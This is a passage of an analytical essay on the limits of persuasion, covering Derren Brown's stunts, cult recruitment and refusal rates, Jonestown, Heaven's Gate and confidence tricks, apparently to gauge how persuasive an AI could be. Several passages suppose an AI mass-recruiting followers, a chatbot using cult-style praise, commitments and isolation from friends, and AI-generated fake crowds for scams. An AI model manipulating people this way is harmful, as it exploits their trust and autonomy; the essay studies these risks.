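Three of the four people given the chance to rob someone did so. That is an impressive rate, but the three were also drawn from thirteen people at the seminar, and from however many answered the advertisements. Nobody knows how the other nine would have behaved, because they never had the chance.

Two of the finalists, Danny and Victoria, had refused to complete the Milgram test, but both committed the robbery. Brown had chosen Danny partly because his refusal showed strength of character. Another finalist, Ally, had gone all the way to 450 volts but walked past the guard. The sample is tiny, but it is evidence against the idea that Brown simply found the four most obedient people. The participants also knew that Brown was a television illusionist and that he had given them toy guns. Orne and Evans's subjects had worked out that a responsible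 experimenter would protect them, and Brown's may have reasoned the same way.

In *Pushed to the Edge* (2016), also known as *The Push*, Derren Brown tried to get someone to push a man off a roof. He explains in Channel 4's *Derren Brown interview for Pushed to the Edge* that he was looking for compliance and used a test to narrow the group to his favourites. In *The edge of ethics*, a letter to *The Psychologist*, trainee clinical psychologist Wilkinson (2016) identifies this as an Asch-style conformity test, which checks whether people will go along with a group that is doing something odd or plainly wrong. Brown concludes that we are all susceptible to this kind of influence. Wilkinson replies that Brown chose his main subject because the man was more likely than most people to comply.

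That subject was Chris Kingston, a 29-year-old director of a printing and design company. According to Anna Leszkiewicz's (2016) review in the *New Statesman*, the producers told him he had failed his audition, then used contacts at his workplace to introduce him to their actors. At a fake charity auction, the actors got him to put vegetarian labels on meat sausage rolls. Later they had him hide the body of a donor who seemed to have died, and then impersonate the donor. Brown relied on the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which people who agree to a small request find it harder to refuse a slightly larger one. On the roof, Kingston refused to push. The programme then revealed that three other people had gone through the same evening and all had pushed.

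It is hard to say how much the gradual steps contributed. Orne and Evans tried to test something similar by leaving out the harmless objects for one group of six. Two of these subjects still reached for the snake and threw the liquid, and a third took the coin out of the acid. But the two experimenters had misunderstood each other about how much pressure to apply, so the result is nearly useless. Besides the gradual steps, Brown used 70 actors, more than 50 cameras, a fake corpse and recorded celebrity endorsements. Leszkiewicz thought each added prop made the stunt less relevant to everyday life. The actors also make the stunt weaker evidence of Brown's own talent, because everyone Kingston could turn to for a second opinion was working for Brown.

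She found the opening sequence more frightening. A man rang a café, claimed to be a policeman, and told a waiter that a customer had abducted the child with her. Within seconds the waiter had taken the child. We cannot tell from one filmed success how many other waiters would have hung up. But the trick needs neither a corpse nor a waiter with weak morals, since a waiter who believed the caller's lie would have had a decent reason to act.

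### Suggestion without the screening

Brown once used almost no screening. In *How to Control the Nation* (2009), he broadcast a short film that he said could stick viewers to their seats, then spoke by telephone to people who reported that they could not get up. More than three million people watched. If the film had worked on only one viewer in a thousand, it would have affected about 3,000 people, far more than he needed for a phone-in. The viewers he spoke to had selected themselves, as the students with the stuck hands had.

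Hypnosis can have real effects on those who respond to it, as the studies of pain relief suggest. Macmillan's *Hypnosis*, part of another textbook, describes a hypnotised guest at Prince Albert's birthday celebrations in 1849 who had been told to ignore loud noises and did not flinch when someone fired a pistol near his face. Even in an unselected group, most people outside the highly responsive minority would respond to a few simple suggestions. Who responds may also vary with the setting, since Brown thinks someone unmoved by a stage hypnotist might respond well to a doctor's placebo.

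None of this amounts to control over what people are willing to do, but people can still be harmed. Heap has prepared evidence for cases in which patients alleged that they were indecently assaulted during hypnosis and could not resist. He does not think hypnosis itself creates that kind of obedience. If he is right, the danger to such patients comes from trusting the other person, as Orne and Evans's students did, without the precautions that protected those students.

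## How high-demand groups recruit, and how many people refuse

Sociologists and psychiatrists have attended workshops run by high-demand groups and counted how many guests came back. The best counts come from studies of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. In the 1970s the church invited young people to a short residential workshop and urged them to stay for longer courses. Many people thought the workshops brainwashed guests.

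### Two counts of workshop guests

Eileen Barker took part in workshops and gave the guests questionnaires. Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) follows about 1,000 people who went to an overnight programme in 1979. For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter gave guests a set of psychological tests at several points in a 21-day sequence of workshops.

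| Stage | Barker's guests | Galanter's guests |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Left after it | about 90% | 71% |
| Went on | about 10% | 29% |
| Joined | 8% (for more than a week) | 9% |
| Still members two years later | under 4% | – |

Galanter's guests stayed longer, but about the same share joined. Sources differ on Barker's figure for the share who joined for more than a week. A 1984 review in The Spectator gives 10%, while the economist Laurence Iannaccone, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, says only that it was below 25%. They agree that 4% or 5% remained after a year or two.

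The recruiters worked hard for these results, never leaving a guest alone and showering each one with compliments. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". The Spectator's reviewer concluded that such methods "work a bit, but not very well".

Critics of the movement have replied that 4% is remarkably high. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward when he called them, and those who did went home to their families and jobs. But people who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group have already shown more interest than people in a stadium crowd. Iannaccone also reports that fewer than one in 200 of all the people who visited a Moonie centre were in the movement two years later. If 4% of workshop guests stayed that long, no more than about one visitor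 in eight can have gone to a workshop (0.5 ÷ 4). Neither figure counts people who walked past the recruiter in the street.

Some guests did not know what they were attending. Galanter later wrote that about half the new members in the early 1970s were recruited through deception, and that recruiters around San Francisco generally worked covertly. This manipulation probably got more people to the first workshop, but it may also have lowered the share who joined, since a guest who came for a pleasant weekend is less likely to join than one who came to hear about Moon.

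### Who joined

In Galanter's tests, guests who stayed after the first weekend felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. But the 9% who joined held the same beliefs as those who dropped out later and felt just as close to the group, so the workshop had apparently convinced both about equally. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside the group.

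John Lofland and Rodney Stark had reached a similar view by watching the same church when it had almost no American members. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) disguises the church as the "Divine Precepts" and calls its missionary "Miss Lee". She arrived in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and won five committed converts in two years. The group had 15 more by mid-1963 and over 150 members by the end of 1964. Lofland and Stark thought that a convert had to meet seven conditions, which worked like a funnel because each ruled out more people:

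1. The person feels acute and lasting tension, for example over a bad marriage or a thwarted ambition.
2. He looks for religious solutions instead of psychiatric or political ones.
3. He has found the ordinary churches inadequate and sees himself as a religious seeker.
4. He meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or a failure at college.
5. He has or forms an emotional bond with a member.
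6. He has few close ties outside the group, or none that hold him back.
7. He spends time with committed members every day.

People who met all but the last condition professed the belief without giving their lives to it. Miss Lee's original five were a housewife, two of her neighbours, the husband of one neighbour and the husband's workmate. They professed belief for many months but committed themselves only after she moved into the married couple's house. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee herself had grown attached to Moon's circle in Korea while she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Personal ties could also lead people to leave. A newly married student with strong ties to the group gave it up because his wife was unhappy there, though he still thought the message was probably true.

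Lofland and Stark had complete information on only 15 converts. They had few notes on people who never joined, so they could not establish that the conditions they linked to conversion were rarer in that group.

### Testing the seven conditions

David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested the list on another movement, the Buddhist group Nichiren Shoshu, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980). Snow took part in the group for a year and a half, and the two also collected 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to classify. Friends or relatives had recruited 82% of these members. Only 22% had been religious seekers. About 72% reported something that might count as a turning point, such as a divorce or a lost job, but Snow and Phillips doubted that such events could be identified reliably afterwards.

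They had similar doubts about whether personal tension set converts apart. Members reported about three personal problems each from before they joined, but surveys found that problems were also common among Americans in general. In a 1957 survey, 75% of adults reported trouble in raising their children. Some converts only came to see their old lives as unhappy after joining. One said he had thought he was a saint before he chanted, and then realised what a rotten person he had been. A movement that teaches people to see their old lives as miserable will collect many stories of misery, whatever those lives were like.

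Converts did not need weak ties outside the movement either, since it encouraged members to stay close to family and colleagues, who were potential recruits. Only bonds with members and intensive contact with them still appeared necessary. The testimonies are also biased, because they come from a newspaper that exists partly to win recruits and prints the stories of the movement's keenest members.

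Arthur Greil and David Rudy compared ten case studies in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (1984). Bonds with members mattered in eight of them, and intensive contact in at least nine. Seeking and weak outside ties each appeared in six, and Greil and Rudy found that they mattered mainly in groups that outsiders despised and that required a break with one's old life, such as the Moonies. A respectable group can reach people through friends who belong, but people seldom come across a despised one unless they are looking. According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry on Lofland, he later said that the model was never meant for wider use.

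*Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) reports that Snow and two colleagues found that every movement they examined except Hare Krishna recruited more than half its members through friends or family, and several recruited over 90% that way. Stark says that Mormon missionaries convert about one in 1,000 people they visit unannounced, but half of those they meet by arrangement in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

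The friend's influence does not explain all of that difference. Stark notes that friends have often made the person seriously interested before missionaries arrive. Members also choose whom to invite, and people with no interest decline. Cold approaches can matter too, especially to a new movement that has few members and therefore few friends of members. Among 166 early Mormons at Kirtland, Ohio, whose introduction to the church is on record, 47% had heard of it through missionaries or printed material, according to Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022).

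### Stark's arithmetic for early Christianity

Recruitment through friends is slow, so it may seem unable to explain the great religions. Historians used to assume that Christianity must have grown through mass conversions. In *The Rise of Christianity*, Stark replied with compound growth, which Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Stark assumed 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and growth of 40% a decade. By 350, after 31 decades, there would be

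1,000 × 1.4^31 ≈ 34 million

At a growth rate of 40% a decade, the number of Christians in the Roman Empire, which had about 60 million people, stays small for a long time. It is about 7,500 in AD 100 and 218,000 in 200, then reaches 6.3 million in 300. This rate is about 3.4% a year, or one additional person a year for every 29 Christians, counting both births and converts and subtracting deaths. Mormonism sustained a similar rate for a century, growing by about 43% a decade between 1880 and 1980.

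Steady growth therefore makes mass conversions unnecessary, but it doesn't show that none happened. The same average could hide long lulls and sudden bursts. The calculation is also extremely sensitive to the rate:

| Growth per decade from 1,000 in AD 40 | Christians in 300 | Christians in 350 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 million | 3.4 million |
| 40% | 6.3 million | 34 million |
| 50% | 38 million | 288 million |

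At 50% growth per decade, by 350 there would have been almost five times as many Christians as people in the empire. Even at 40%, Christians would have outnumbered the empire's population by 370, so growth had to slow at some point. From 312, Christianity also had the support of the emperor Constantine, which is a different means of influence from friendship.

The starting figure is a guess. Psephizo's *What will revival look like?* points out that Stark was sceptical of the Book of Acts, which describes thousands of early converts. If there were 5,000 Christians in AD 40, growth of only about 32% a decade would produce the same 6.3 million in 300. In *playing with the numbers of christians*, the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman objects that the starting figure is too high. He starts with about 20 followers who came to believe in the resurrection soon after Jesus died, and needs growth of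 56% a decade to reach 6 million by 312. The end figure is also an estimate, based on the common view that a tenth of the empire was then Christian. Stark's rate is roughly whatever connects the two estimates, so the smooth curve is not independent evidence that growth was smooth. But Ehrman reports elsewhere that the Roman historian Keith Hopkins checked the calculation for plausibility and adopted it.

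None of these uncertainties helps the argument from famous persuaders much. Jesus died before the calculation starts, so nearly everyone it counts joined without hearing him speak. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, describes the underlying assumption as people converting people, with unbelievers more likely to meet a believer as the number of believers grows. Christianity may still have needed an exceptional founder to win its first 1,000 believers, but winning the next several million depended on ordinary believers with unbelieving friends.

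### Joseph Smith and Muhammad

The same reasoning works less well for Joseph Smith's lifetime. His church had six members in April 1830 and 280 by the end of that year, and Stark says that most of the earliest members were relatives and close friends. At 40% growth a decade, the church would have had about 460 members by 1845, but it had 30,332. Growth through friends can be much faster than 40% a decade, but the speed here still needs an explanation, and Smith's personal gifts are a reasonable candidate.

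Joseph Smith's own persuasiveness does not fully explain the growth of Mormonism. More than 100 of the first 280 members came from the congregation of Sidney Rigdon, an Ohio preacher who converted. From 1837 Smith also sent missionaries to Britain, where they won many converts without him. By 1850, six years after a mob killed Smith, British converts made up more than three-quarters of the 51,839 Mormons, counting those who had emigrated to America. Excluding the British, membership had fallen since 1845. The sociologist Rodney Stark attributes the British success partly to the misery of industrial towns and to the free seats in Mormon halls, since most other churches charged rent for pews. The church also chartered ships to America, and from 1849 it lent emigrants money for the journey. Large families later added to the growth. Shepherd and Shepherd report in *Growth, Activity, and Recruitment*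 that the church baptised 14,412 children and 7,877 converts in 1940.

The traditional accounts of Muhammad also begin with family and friends, including his wife Khadija, his young cousin Ali and his friend Abu Bakr. Stark's reasoning fits those years in Mecca, when the following was small, but it does not explain what came next. Muhammad moved to Medina in 622 after reaching an agreement with people there, then built alliances and fought wars. His successors conquered an empire, where much of the population became Muslim only over several generations. Conquest alone doesn't make people believe, but it gave Muslims rulers, laws and social advantages that a persecuted group in Mecca could not have offered. Alexander credits one man with the results of all this when he ranks Muhammad above Hitler and Hubbard. Muhammad's skill probably mattered most in winning the first believers and the allies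 in Medina, and no one recorded how many people he failed to convince.

### Low success rates and large followings

The refusal rates are strong evidence against the idea that cult recruiters can convert almost anyone, but recruiters can still do harm. A method that converts 4% of people, or even one in 200, can build a large following if it reaches enough of them. Scientology may be an example. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* repeats a rough estimate from 2000 that 8 million people had ever been exposed to Scientology and 150,000 of them, just under 2%, were active members. Both totals are doubtful, and the estimation method could be off by a lot, but a high success rate isn't needed to explain Hubbard's following.

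The Mormon missions have better figures. A missionary makes thousands of contacts a year and converts perhaps four to seven people, according to The Perfect Response's *What We Can Learn From the Persuasion of LDS Missionaries*. Shepherd and Shepherd count 2,216 missionaries and 7,877 converts in 1940, and 43,651 missionaries and 330,877 converts in 1990. The number of missionaries grew about twentyfold, while annual converts per missionary only doubled, from 3.6 to 7.6. Most of the increase in converts therefore came with the larger number of missionaries, though the number of members who introduced their friends also grew.

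An AI could hold far more conversations than any missionary force. If it approached 10 million people and recruited them at the rate the Moonies recruited visitors to their centres, it could have up to 50,000 committed followers after two years without being any more persuasive than the Moonies were. Matching that rate is a big assumption, because the Moonies gave their prospects company, meals and a weekend away, and studies of conversion suggest that this contact mattered more than the doctrine. The contact also limited the group's size, since every guest took up members' time, and its full-time American membership never exceeded a few thousand.

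## How high-demand groups hold their members

More than half of the workshop guests who joined the Unification Church in Barker's study had left within two years, and they had not been locked in. Some groups have kept members for decades, or until they died. These groups use many methods besides talk, so to judge their founders as persuaders, we need to know how much those other methods contributed.

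### From the welcome to the cost of leaving

A newcomer usually meets these methods in a rough order, although few groups use all of them. The first is warmth, such as the compliments and constant company that Moonie recruiters gave their guests. The group then asks for small commitments, as Derren Brown did in *The Push*, and builds up from an evening to a weekend, then to a donation or a move into a shared house. People who have already given something tend to look for reasons it was worth giving.

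The group then fills the member's evenings, so old friends drift away, and its leaders may say that outsiders are hostile or ignorant. The member loses the people who might have offered a second opinion. Long working hours and late meetings leave members too tired to think much about leaving, let alone arrange it.

Members who must confess their faults in public, and who know that a friend may report a private complaint, learn to hide their doubts. Suppose that 60 of a group's 100 members have serious doubts and none of them says so. Each doubter sees 99 people who seem convinced, and may conclude that the fault is his own. Social proof (the tendency to treat what others believe as evidence of what is right) then supports the group's beliefs, even though most members doubt them.

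By this stage a member may have given the group his savings, and may depend on it for a home and a job. Punishment of doubt adds shame or physical fear. Leaving can also mean losing a spouse or children who stay. A member will stay as long as

value of life inside + cost of leaving > value of life outside

Someone who rates life in the group at 3 out of 10 and life outside at 6 will still stay if the hardship of leaving amounts to 4 points. Persuasion changes the two ratings by making the group seem better and the outside world worse. Guards, debts and confiscated passports add to the hardship of leaving. An observer who sees only that the member stayed cannot tell which of these kept him there.

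### Prisoners in China and Korea

Most theories of how groups control people go back to Communist China. The American journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950 to describe how the Chinese government seemed to make people cooperate. When the Korean War ended in 1953, the psychologist Edgar Schein and the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton were among those who interviewed returning American prisoners.

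Schein divided what he called "coercive persuasion" into three stages. In unfreezing, captors use isolation, exhaustion and humiliation to break down a prisoner's self-image. In changing, the prisoner adopts a new one, often from cellmates who have already reformed. In refreezing, the people around him reward the new views until they feel like his own. Schein stressed that the prisoner could not leave, which distinguishes coercive persuasion from a weekend workshop.

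Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) draws on interviews with 25 Westerners and with 15 Chinese who had fled after indoctrination in universities. He met some of them regularly for more than a year. He listed eight features of an environment built for "thought reform":

- control of all communication
- events that leaders stage to look spontaneous or fated
- a demand for purity
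- compulsory confession
- a doctrine beyond question
- jargon that cuts thought short
- doctrine that overrides personal experience
- a claim to decide who deserves to exist

Lifton found that most of his Western subjects had not become lasting converts, and that much of the effect faded after release.

The Korean War prison camps allow a rough test of the popular idea that the Chinese could brainwash anyone. Captors controlled the prisoners' food, news and company for as long as three years. About 3,600 Americans returned in the main exchange of 1953, and 21, or roughly 0.6%, refused to go home. The truce gave men who refused 90 days in a neutral compound to reconsider. One of the 21, Clarence Adams, a black soldier who had grown up poor in Memphis, later said he had hoped to escape American racism. He returned to the United States in 1966, and most of the others eventually left China too.

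Few prisoners refused to go home, but that is a demanding test, and the programme could still have had some effect. A man could come home with somewhat changed opinions, and many more prisoners signed petitions or made broadcasts. But those acts could also earn a prisoner better treatment, so they are poor evidence of belief.

More than 22,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused repatriation, including about two-thirds of the Chinese. Hardly anyone in the West called this brainwashing. Many of the Chinese had served in the Nationalist army that lost the civil war to the Communists, and anti-communist prisoners controlled some of the compounds by violence. Earlier loyalties and force among prisoners can evidently produce far more refusals than lectures.

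### Later frameworks

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had also studied prisoners from the Korean War, applied these ideas to cults. Her conditions for thought reform include control of a person's time and surroundings, a sense of powerlessness, rewards and punishments that replace old behaviour with new, and a closed system of logic that treats criticism as a fault in the critic. The person must also not know what is happening. Singer thought cults used deception to bring people in, whereas China had used arrest.

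Steven Hassan, a former Moonie who became a counsellor to people leaving cults, sorted the methods these groups use into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion (BITE). His model is a useful checklist for families but weaker as a theory, because armies, monasteries and strict boarding schools also have many of the features, and the model sets no agreed point at which ordinary discipline becomes control.

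Evan Stark, an American sociologist who studied violence between partners, thought that counting assaults missed the main harm in many abusive relationships. He called this harm "coercive control", a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, rules and punishment that removes a person's independence, and compared it to kidnapping. A woman whose husband keeps her wages and checks her phone may know exactly what he is doing and think him entirely in the wrong. Stark's account therefore doesn't require a change of belief, unlike Lifton's or Singer's, and it fits much of what happened to Jim Jones's followers.

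### Peoples Temple

Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in 1955 as a racially integrated church. In the 1960s he predicted a nuclear war and moved the congregation to northern California. By the mid-1970s the Temple had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 members and some influence in San Francisco's city government. Jones taught that members should share all their possessions, as the early Christians had, according to *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ*, an entry in CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic movements.

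Deborah Layton Blakey joined the Temple in 1971, aged 18, to help others and bring some structure to her life. She escaped in 1978 and described the group in *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*. She said that while the Temple was still in California, Jones demanded that members give up all personal life and called those who left traitors. He told black members that they would die in concentration camps if they did not follow him to Guyana, and white members that they were on a secret CIA list. The emotions she remembered best were exhaustion and fear.

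Jones left for Guyana in June 1977 as public criticism grew, and most of the settlers arrived late that summer, though they had prepared for months, according to San Diego State University, which hosts the main archive on the Temple. They gave up apartments, sold houses, closed bank accounts and left jobs, while the Temple vetted those who wanted to go. Jonestown's residents were therefore a selected group with less to return to. Many went gladly. Older people looked forward to a climate like that of the Southern states of their childhood, and younger people to a refuge from racism. Jones's persuasion probably had most of its effect during this period, while people could still refuse to go.

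In the settlement, as Blakey described it, members worked in the fields from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. six days a week and until 2 p.m. on Sundays. They attended meetings six nights a week, and Jones spoke over loudspeakers for an average of six hours a day. They ate mostly rice and beans. Armed guards watched the settlement, and only trusted members on assignments could leave. The Temple also collected over $65,000 a month in its members' Social Security payments. Concerned Relatives' *Will You Help Us Free Our Families?* (1978), an appeal from relatives in the United States, asked Guyana's prime minister to order Jones to remove the guards, return passports and money, and stop censoring mail.

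About once a week Jones declared a "white night". Sirens woke everyone, and some fifty people with rifles went from cabin to cabin to check that nobody stayed behind. One night he told the members to drink a red liquid that he said was poison. Everyone drank, and after 45 minutes he told them that it had been a test of loyalty. Blakey obeyed too, although she was not a believer. She was so tired that she no longer cared whether she lived, and a few months later she was planning her escape.

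The Temple denied all this. Its *Refutation of Blakey affidavit* describes a participatory democracy without corporal punishment, whose leader encouraged disagreement. American consular officers who visited on 7 November 1978 saw no guards or barbed wire, according to a cable released by the US State Department in 2014. But the officers ran out of time to walk round the residential cottages, and Blakey had already warned that Jones drilled members before each visit. Survivors also supported Blakey on the central point. According to Mohmand's *Reconstructing the Jonestown Narrative*, the teacher Odell Rhodes testified at the Guyanese inquest that he had received extra hours of work for asking to leave, and that guards had beaten another man for the same request. The Temple's own tapes record such beatings.

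### How much was persuasion at Jonestown?

On 18 November 1978 Congressman Leo Ryan left Jonestown with a group of members who had asked to go home. Temple gunmen killed him and four others at the airstrip. Jones then told the community that soldiers would come to torture their children and that the only way out was "revolutionary suicide", an idea he had taken from the Black Panthers and given a different meaning. Moore (2020) finds in *Rhetoric, Revolution, and Resistance in Jonestown, Guyana* that talk of martyrdom had pervaded life there. In all, 909 people died in the settlement.

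Many of them cannot have been persuaded in any useful sense. Dieckman (2006), in *Murder vs. Suicide*, breaks down the 913 dead he counts, including those at the airstrip:

| Age | Dead | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or under | 279 | 31% |
| 18 to 64 | about 472 | 52% |
| 65 or over | at least 162 | 18% |

At Jonestown, nurses and parents gave poison to the younger children first. A survivor interviewed in TIME's *Q&A* thought this ensured that the adults would die too, because they then had no reason to live. Some of the elderly could not have resisted. About half of the dead, plus an unknown number of older people who could have resisted, might have died voluntarily.

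Dieckman estimates that only about 75 people truly chose to die, but he assumes that half of one group believed Jones's lies and that half of another were too frightened or confused to choose. Tim Carter, who lived in Jonestown and escaped that day, estimates in *Murder or Suicide* (2006) that 90% were murdered. He reaches that figure by adding together children, old people and those who received injections, without allowing for overlap. The number of injections is also uncertain, because Guyana's chief pathologist gave figures ranging from fewer than 20 to more than 180. Neither estimate is very reliable, though Carter saw at least two dozen bodies with signs of injection, in places such as the neck and the cheek.

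He also reports two other useful comparisons. In September 1977 Jones twice asked about 700 residents who wanted to commit revolutionary suicide. Two voted for it on the first day and three on the second. Fourteen months later nearly everyone present died. Of roughly 300 full-time members who were elsewhere in November 1978, two killed themselves. They had heard the same preaching for years, but they were not in the pavilion with armed guards and dying children around them. The comparison is imperfect because they may have been less committed or have heard the news only after it was over, but the gap is too large for preaching alone to plausibly explain it.

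There is also serious evidence against coercion at Jonestown. The guards drank the poison too, and by the end nobody was holding a gun on them. San Diego State University's *Should the deaths in Jonestown be considered as suicides or murders?* quotes the sociologist John R. Hall, who notes that only one woman opposed the plan at length and that no one tried to tip over the vat. That woman, Christine Miller, argued for the children's lives and suggested moving to Russia, and the crowd argued back. One American official who heard the tape of the meeting reportedly thought it showed a collective decision without coercion. But Jones controlled what the machine recorded, and the tape has as many as 80 audible edits, according to the November 18 Project's *Transcribing Q042, The Death Tape*.

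Outward agreement was also a poor guide to belief, since some members who seemed willing to die escaped minutes later. Stanley Clayton, a cook, told the guards he was ready to die, embraced one of them, and then ran into the bushes. Rhodes escaped by leaving with a nurse who was fetching a stethoscope.

Jones persuaded thousands of people to join an unusual church and about a thousand to move to the jungle, which is considerable evidence of skill. The deaths are much weaker evidence, because by then he had guns, and the members were hungry and miles from the nearest airstrip. He also expected to need force. Before the deaths, Blakey (1978) said in a sworn statement to the American vice consul that there were plans to kill members unwilling to die.

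### Heaven's Gate

In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, including their leader, Marshall Applewhite, died by suicide in a rented house near San Diego. Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles had founded the group in 1974 and taught that followers could leave human life for a higher one aboard a spacecraft. The group used little force. Members could leave, and most people who ever joined did. Over the next year, two former members who lived on their own killed themselves in the same belief, with nobody there to make them.

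Heaven's Gate is therefore better evidence than Jonestown that a leader can bring people to accept death through belief. But selection explains much of the members' acceptance. The group attracted several hundred followers in the mid-1970s, and from 1976 a core of a few dozen stopped recruiting and lived like monks. The sociologists Robert Balch and David Taylor spent about three months under cover in the group in the 1970s and found that recruits were mostly people already seeking something like it. Two decades of departures then removed most of the doubters, though some of the 39 who died had joined much later.

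Heaven's Gate held its members partly through the way they lived, as well as through Applewhite's teaching. They shared houses and money, cut ties with their families, and followed detailed rules for daily life. Applewhite had about twenty years with some of them. When Nettles died of cancer in 1985, he had to revise the teaching that believers would board the spacecraft in their living bodies, and those who stayed accepted the change. A persuader with that much time can apparently get a few dozen self-selected people to do almost anything, but the case gives no evidence that Applewhite could have done the same with the people who left.

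### The brainwashing dispute

In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The task force argued in its report that cults used these methods to recruit and control members. In May 1987 the association's board on social and ethical responsibility rejected the report for lacking scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it lacked enough information to take a position, though people who think brainwashing is a myth often cite its decision as if it had settled the matter.

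Scholars of new religions, such as Barker and the forensic psychologist Dick Anthony, pointed to the high rates of refusal and departure. They also worried that the theory excused coercion by relatives, who in the 1970s hired "deprogrammers" to seize adult converts and hold them, sometimes for days, until they gave up their faith. Clinicians replied that they were treating former members with real injuries, and that sociologists relied too much on groups that let them in. Both sides had biased samples, because unhappy former members are more likely to see a therapist and contented members are more likely to welcome a visiting sociologist.

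Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the concept of brainwashing, used it to explain why some members cannot bring themselves to leave, not why people join. His version is consistent with the high refusal rates, since a group could fail to recruit nine guests in ten and still make leaving unbearable for a small core. It is hard to test, though, because strong attachment and sincere belief also make leaving unbearable. American courts were sceptical of stronger versions of the theory. In 1990 a federal judge excluded testimony from the psychologist Margaret Singer that Scientology had brainwashed a man on trial for fraud.

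Some legislators have written laws against coercion that do not require proof that the victim's beliefs changed. In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to engage repeatedly or continuously in controlling or coercive behaviour that has a serious effect on someone, meaning that the victim fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers alarm or distress that substantially harms daily life. The offence requires that the offender knew or ought to have known the behaviour would have this effect, and the maximum sentence is five years. It applies only between partners, former partners and family members, so it does not cover a guru and an unrelated follower. French law is closer to the brainwashing theory. Since 2001 it has punished people who exploit someone in a state of "psychological subjection", including when techniques that impair judgement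 produced that state.

### What the levers require

| Lever | People on the spot | Control of a place | Power over housing or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense welcome | Helps | No | No |
| Small commitments | No | No | No |
| Separation from outsiders | Only to enforce it | Only to enforce it | No |
| Control of time and sleep | To enforce it | Usually | Helps |
| Confession and informing | Informers help | No | No |
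| Dependence for home and income | No | For housing | Yes |
| Punishment of doubt | For violence, not for shaming | No | For fines |
| Preventing departure | Guards | Yes | Passports and savings |

The methods that need neither a physical place nor control over housing and money are mostly the early ones, and they are also the easiest to walk away from, as most of the Moonies' guests did. A persuader who works only through words, as a chatbot does, could still praise someone, ask for small commitments, hear confessions and criticize the person's friends. But the person would keep a home, a bank account and the option of not replying. Applewhite came closest to holding people under those conditions, but he still had a shared house and a group that had been losing its doubters for twenty years.

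## How confidence tricksters choose and keep their victims

A confidence trickster lacks the holds that kept people in Jonestown. His mark (intended victim) is usually a stranger with a home, savings and friends, who can walk away at any time. Tricksters use more than talk to get a mark's savings, so their success is weaker evidence of persuasive skill than it appears.

### The long con

The linguist David Maurer learned the methods of American swindlers while studying their slang, and described those methods in *The Big Con* (1940). In a short con, the swindlers take whatever money the victim is carrying. A long con lasts for days or weeks, and the victim goes home to fetch more money.

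An early version of the big con, "the wire", relied on betting shops getting their racing results by telegraph. The trickster claimed to know a telegraph employee who would hold back the results for a few minutes, so that he and the victim could bet on a race that was already over. CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* gives the tricksters' names for the later stages, such as the "convincer" for the early win and the "blowoff" for the exit.

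| Stage | What happens | Main lever |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the mark | A "roper" chats to travellers on trains and ships until he meets a suitable one | Selection |
| Gaining trust | The roper keeps him company and introduces a well-connected partner | Friendship, apparent status |
| The story | The partner explains the secret way to win | Greed, secrecy |
| Small early win | The mark places a modest bet and collects real money | Evidence he can check |
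| Large stake | The gang sends him for all the money he can raise | Commitment, social proof, hurry |
| Exit | Something goes wrong, the money is lost, and a staged fight or other alarm hurries him out of town | Fear, shame |

The early win works well on cautious people. A sensible man who doubts a scheme will try it with a small sum first, and the gang lets him. His test doesn't expose the fraud because the gang is willing to pay him $200 to get $20,000 from him.

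Ropers looked for marks who had a fairly large amount of money and were willing to join a scheme they knew was dishonest, according to adiamond.me's *The Big Con* (2023), a review of Maurer's book. They had to meet many people to find such men. *Ace of Spades*, a page about the Blonger brothers' gang in Denver, describes swarms of ropers roaming the streets and sizing up passers-by. The gang also relied on a "fixer", who paid off city hall, the courts and the police.

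Ropers and their partners still needed the skill to keep up a conversation on any subject and improvise when a victim did something unexpected. But nobody recorded how many travellers changed the subject or got off the train, and much of what Maurer knew came from swindlers, who had good reasons to remember their successes.

### The staged betting shop

The mark placed his bets in a "big store", a fake betting shop. Salon (1999) describes the shop as having betting windows, chalkboards, a ticker-tape machine and smoke-filled rooms. Up to several dozen actors played the clerks and the other gamblers for a percentage of the takings.

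The actors posing as customers in the betting shop created false social proof. If thirty strangers had found the shop independently and were calmly betting large sums there, that would be fairly good evidence that it paid its winners. The mark wrongly assumed that they were independent. All thirty worked for the same gang, so their behaviour was no better evidence than one man's word.

Street gamblers get the same effect more cheaply in three-card monte, in which players bet on which of three face-down cards is the winner. The dealer can switch cards by sleight of hand, but the computer scientist Frank Stajano and the magician Paul Wilson think this is the least important part. In *Understanding Scam Victims* (2011), they explain that most of the players are "shills", accomplices who pretend to be ordinary customers. If a mark bets on the right card, a shill bets more, and the dealer takes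 only the larger bet. Another shill may then bend a corner of the winning card to "help" the mark, who stakes more money and finds that the bent card is now a losing one.

A big store needed enough income to pay several dozen people, so most swindlers could not afford to run one. AI might be able to supply fake crowds for much less.

### Why scam emails look implausible

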